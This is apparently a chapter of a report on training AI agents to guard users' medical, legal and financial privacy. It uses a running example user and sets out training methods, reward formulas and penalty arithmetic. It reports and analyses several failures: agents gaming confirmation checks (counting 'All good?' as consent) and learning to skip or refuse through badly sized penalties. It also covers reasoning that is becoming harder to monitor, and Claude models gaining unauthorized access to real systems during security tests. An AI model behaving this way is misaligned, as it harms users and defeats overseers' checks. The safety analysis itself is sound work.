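Demonstrations show the model whole tasks done well, and it learns to produce similar work. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a dilemma much like those in the test and did nothing wrong. This cut misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

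The researchers also trained a model on examples less similar to the test, in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. About 3 million tokens (fragments of words) of this advice matched the result from roughly 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had revised each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view, and when the researchers skipped that step, misbehavior rose from about 1% to 19%.

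A demonstration for Ruth's agent should therefore include the reason for each careful step. If the agent leaves the side-effects question on Helen's refill form blank, the example should explain that a clinician will rely on the answer as Helen's own. However, these experiments tested behavior such as refusing to blackmail someone, which is quite different from noticing that a to-do list mentions the vet. They didn't measure oversharing or skipped confirmations, so they are better evidence for the method in general than for its effect in a mailbox.

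### Preferences judged against a written standard

A developer can also have the model write two answers and a judge choose the better one. Training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, the judge is another model that compares the answers against written principles. If Ruth's employer asks for proof that she needs time off, a judge applying a principle such as "reveal only what the recipient needs" should choose the one-line note over the psychiatrist's letter.

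This method works only as well as its judge. When Kutasov's team used Anthropic's existing preference model to select demonstrations, the results were worse than with a simple filter. The team believes the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging appropriate behavior in such situations.

Judges also disagree about privacy. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compared four advanced models as judges of whether a message leaked something. Pairs of judges averaged 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The average rose to 0.71 when the judges could see how people had labeled other answers to the same task, and why. A written standard for medical or legal mail probably needs a collection of decided cases to go with it.

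Preference training can also cover several cooperating agents. *PrivAct* (2026) built privacy preferences into each agent in such a group and reduced the leakage rate by 12.32% while keeping helpfulness similar. This matters if Ruth's agent passes jobs to a specialist bill-paying agent, because either agent could reveal too much.

### Reasoning over the rules first

In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. A model with the rules in its prompt writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a second model discards poor attempts. The developer then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so it has to recall the rules itself. The developer then trains the model further with reinforcement learning, using a judge with access to the rules to score its answers.

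*Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a similar sequence for privacy law and the EU's AI Act. Its model classified case descriptions by whether HIPAA, the GDPR or the AI Act permitted the conduct, prohibited it or didn't apply. Training began with 5,080 worked examples of legal reasoning from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

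Average accuracy across the three laws rose from 70.7% for the original model to 88.3%. General reasoning training added 9 points, the legal examples added almost 8, and reinforcement learning added less than one.

The HIPAA result is weaker than it looks because the test set was small. The collection contained only 211 HIPAA cases, 19 of them prohibited, and the researchers kept about a fifth of the 211 for testing. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 86.0% to 88.4%, which matches one more correct answer out of 43. There were far more GDPR cases, but 78% of them were prohibited, so a program that always answered "prohibited" would score about 78%, compared with 92% for the trained model.

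The verdicts also share the weakness of other privacy quizzes, because a model can give the right answer and still act carelessly.

Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to why a model acted. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Rewarding an agent for writing well about confidentiality might teach it to do only that, without protecting confidential information, so the reward should depend mainly on what the agent does.

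### Rewarding the right disclosure

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded models for what they disclosed. GPT-4 invented 729 tasks, each with some information the task required and some that the model should withhold. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) gives the reward, which software calculates by searching the answer for keywords:

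reward = (required keywords present ÷ all required keywords) − (restricted keywords present ÷ all restricted keywords)

An answer in the wrong format scores −1. Suppose Ruth's payment note needs her name and an invoice number, and should leave out "PTSD" and "psychiatrist". A note with only the two required items scores 1. If it also includes "PTSD", it scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A note containing all four items scores 0. An empty note also scores 0, so the model can't earn a good score by leaving everything out.

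After this training, the small model Qwen2.5-7B included everything required and nothing restricted in 48.4% of test tasks, up from 29.7%. Another small model, Mistral-7B, improved from 24.5% to 73.4%. The test set held only 73 tasks, and the keyword search can easily miss disclosures. For example, a note mentioning "trauma counseling" would reveal Ruth's condition without containing either restricted word.

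A single score also doesn't show which part of an answer was wrong. *It Takes Two* (2026) replaces the score with two teachers, both copies of the model being trained. The model first explains why each piece of information should or shouldn't be shared. One copy gets the reasons for sharing and the other gets the reasons for withholding, and training moves the model toward words to which both copies give a high probability. This raised Qwen3-4B's share of fully correct answers from 26.0% to 57.3%, compared with 26.9% using Lan's reward. When the teachers got only keyword lists, the share was 45.2%, so reasons helped here too.

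Tamber's team based their reward on people's judgments instead. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people, who marked whether each message leaked something sensitive or omitted something the task needed. They then compared three rewards for training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model:

| Training | Leaked | Omitted something needed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
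| Keyword reward | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Reward model trained on the annotations | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge shown the annotations for each task | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The first two rewards reduced leaks partly by making the model say less. Using the judge that could consult the annotations avoided this, partly because of a penalty for very short answers. Two-thirds of the best-trained model's answers were still flawed. GPT-5.5 got 63.2% right without this training, so switching to a better model may help Ruth more than improving a weak model's privacy training.

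Training on single messages also misses mistakes that accumulate across tasks. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes research in which GPT-5's privacy violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks grew from 1 to 40. On a similar test, the two-teacher method kept violations below 5% after 48 tasks, while the untrained model reached about 26%. An agent that manages Ruth's accounts for months needs training episodes that cover more than one email.

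### Simulated accounts and the size of a penalty

A fuller simulation would give the agent an invented portal, bank account and mailbox, and let it choose what to open and whom to pay. Software would record every step and deduct points for breaches. It could easily detect when the agent made a payment above the limit, opened the clinical notes unnecessarily or ticked a box that only Helen may tick. A judge would still have to decide whether a friendly sentence to the insurer revealed the lawyer's opinion.

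Tamber's experiment couldn't teach the model to read less, because the researchers supplied the record of what the agent had already looked up and trained the model only on the final action.

The size of the deduction matters. Suppose an agent that asks Ruth to confirm each new payee completes 80% of its tasks, because she sometimes replies too late. If it skips the confirmation, it completes 95%. Each completed task earns 1 point, and the software catches 30% of skipped confirmations and deducts P points for each. (All figures in this example are illustrative.) The average scores are:

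- asking: 0.80
- skipping: 0.95 − 0.30P

Asking for confirmation scores higher only if 0.30P is more than 0.15, so the penalty P must exceed 0.5, or half the value of the task. With a smaller penalty, training would teach the agent to act without asking.

More generally, the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection. If the software caught only 10% of skipped confirmations, the penalty would have to exceed 1.5. The chance of detection may also fall during training, because the agent may find ways to cheat that the software misses, such as asking Ruth "All good?" and counting her answer as consent to a payment. People should inspect a sample of episodes to measure how much cheating the software misses.

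A huge penalty is unsafe because the software also wrongly penalizes some episodes in which the agent did ask. Suppose this happens in 5% of them. Asking then scores 0.80 − 0.05P on average, where P is the penalty, and P must exceed 0.6. But if P exceeds 16, the average score for asking falls below zero, and the agent does better by refusing every task.

Kutasov's team warn that their methods don't stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward, so good documents and demonstrations can't make up for a simulation that rewards the agent for cheating.

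### When the agent should ask

An agent trained only with this penalty would learn to ask about everything, so the developer should also deduct points for needless questions, but not for confirmations the mandate requires. Deducting 0.03 points for each required confirmation would raise the minimum penalty in the first example from 0.5 to 0.6.

For other acts, let q be the chance that Ruth would say no, L the loss if the agent acts against her wishes, and c the cost of a needless question. Acting without asking costs qL on average. Asking costs (1 − q)c, because the question was needless only if she would have said yes. The agent should therefore ask when

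qL > (1 − q)c, or equivalently q > c ÷ (c + L).

Suppose a two-minute interruption costs Ruth $1. For a second $180 bill from the physiotherapist, the threshold is 1/181, or about 0.6%. An identical bill in the same week is surely more likely than that to be a duplicate, so the agent should ask. For a $5 parking fee, the threshold is about 17%, and the agent should normally pay without asking. For the $6,000 surgery deposit, it is under 0.02%, so the agent should almost always ask.

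This formula assumes that Ruth reads the question carefully. If she catches only half the mistakes the agent shows her, asking prevents only half the loss, and the threshold for the second bill rises to about 1.1%. The formula also depends on the agent's estimate of q, and if that estimate is badly wrong, the agent will calculate that it needn't ask. The formula therefore can't replace the rule on fresh consent for acts that bind her.

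In a simulation, the developer can give the invented user hidden preferences, so software can check whether each of the agent's questions was needed. The agent also has to learn what to ask. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi et al., 2025) found that a model's written reasons can reveal what is unclear, and that clarifying it improved the precision of the model's sharing decisions by up to 13.3% and their recall by up to 22.3%. A question about the unclear detail, such as "Is this bill for your visit on Tuesday or Thursday?", is therefore better than "May I proceed?"

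### How well training carries over

An agent trained in a simulated bank will have to work in real ones, and the evidence on whether its habits will transfer is mixed. Kutasov's team found that training on near-copies of their test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training on documents and advice transferred much better. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

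Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, give some reason for optimism. They had AI agents develop training methods for ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But public benchmarks already existed for those faults, while there is no standard test of how an agent handles an opponent's privileged letter in a user's mailbox.

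The privacy experiments show a similar loss. The two-teacher method more than doubled Qwen3-4B's fully correct answers on tasks like those in training. On PrivacyLens, a separate test with tools, it only cut leaks from 41% to 32%. Lan's reward slightly increased leaks on that test for one of the seven models, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct.

Developers should therefore leave one whole type of institution out of training and use it for testing. If an agent trained only on banks and mailboxes also behaves well in a health portal, it has probably learned something more general than the layout of a payment page.

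### Who labels unsettled law

Software can check whether an agent stayed within a $200 limit, but somebody has to decide the right answer when lawyers disagree. For example, courts haven't settled whether a client loses privilege by letting an agent read her lawyer's letters. Hu's model could output only "permitted", "prohibited" or "not applicable", so it couldn't mark a question as unsettled. The researchers also left out conflicts between laws.

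Labeling the agent's conduct would be better than guessing how a court will rule. Lawyers who disagree about privilege might still agree that the agent should leave the letter unopened, tell Ruth about the risk and suggest that she ask her lawyer. That conduct would remain sensible however the courts rule.

In Tamber's study, pairs of annotators agreed about leaks 78% of the time, which is respectable for a question of social norms. Ordinary annotators can probably judge whether an employer needs to see a diagnosis, but not whether an email waives privilege. Developers need labelers who are patients, bank staff and lawyers from both sides of the relevant disputes. Developers shouldn't decide alone whether sending data to their own servers counts as disclosure, because they benefit if it doesn't.

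Where qualified people still disagree, the label should show how they split. For one of their reward models, Tamber's team set the target for each leak to the fraction of annotators who had reported it. An even split among experts could also signal that the agent should ask the user.

### What to learn and what to look up

When the deadline for hospitals to release records changes in July 2027, an agent that learned the old deadline in training could keep calculating the wrong date for years. Other rules, such as those on recording calls and liability for unauthorized payments, vary by location. An agent should look up such rules for the right place and date, using a source its developer maintains, and record which version it used.

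Habits that apply almost everywhere should be trained into the model's weights. These include leaving out information the recipient doesn't need, stopping when clearly blocked, and never making up a patient's answer. The agent must also learn to recognize when a legal question has come up, because it won't look up a deadline if it doesn't notice that one might apply.

Tamber's results offer some indirect support for looking rules up. The judge that could read the annotations produced better agents than the reward model trained on them. But those annotations concerned the very task being judged, and a statute is rarely that specific. Shi and colleagues also found that agents can misapply a rule that is in front of them.

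Agents need practice applying rules they have just read. A simulation could change the rules between episodes, setting the records deadline at 10 days in one invented state and 40 in another. To succeed in both, an agent would have to read each state's rule carefully instead of relying on a memorized number.

### Training without real patients or clients

Developers should be most reluctant to train models on the best examples of medical and legal mail. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised not to train models on data from their health features, and removing names from a lawyer's letter does little to protect the client if the facts still identify them.

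Tamber's team used invented scenarios because collecting and sharing real ones would violate people's privacy. They started each scenario with a random first name from US birth records, and models invented the person, the story, the messages and the agent's earlier steps. The researchers kept only scenarios in which an agent leaked something. The models produced far too many medical stories, so the researchers limited how many they used.

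Invented mail may still be too tidy. A real hospital bill can have a missing page, a code nobody recognizes and a due date that contradicts the cover letter. Billing clerks, bank dispute staff and lawyers could write cases from experience, with the facts changed. Hu's team took real cases from public court records, but those over-represent disputes serious enough to reach a court. Before release, a developer could also ask volunteers to try the agent in their own accounts, with informed consent and under tight limits.

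### Training or outside limits

When a rule can be stated exactly, limits outside the model enforce it far more reliably than any training method described here. A bank can enforce the limits in a token even if the model reasons badly. Developers and banks should use such limits for amounts, payees, expiry dates and access to whole categories of records.

They are much less useful for judgments about language. A mail filter can block the word "PTSD", but it can't easily tell that "Much better, thanks!" may damage an injury claim. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes research on both training a model to reason about privacy and adding a separate module called PrivacyChecker to an agent. A separate checker can help only if it accounts for what each recipient needs, which the filter that Goel and Gurevych tested did not do.

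Outside limits can also fail through human error. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, after a setup mistake left a contractor's test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and a similar one at the UK's AI Security Institute, to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents don't show how often customers' agents misbehave.

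For Ruth, developers should rely mainly on outside limits for payments and on training for correspondence. They should also test the agent in a simulation with the outside limits switched off. Otherwise, a bank that rejects every excessive payment could hide that the agent keeps trying to make them.
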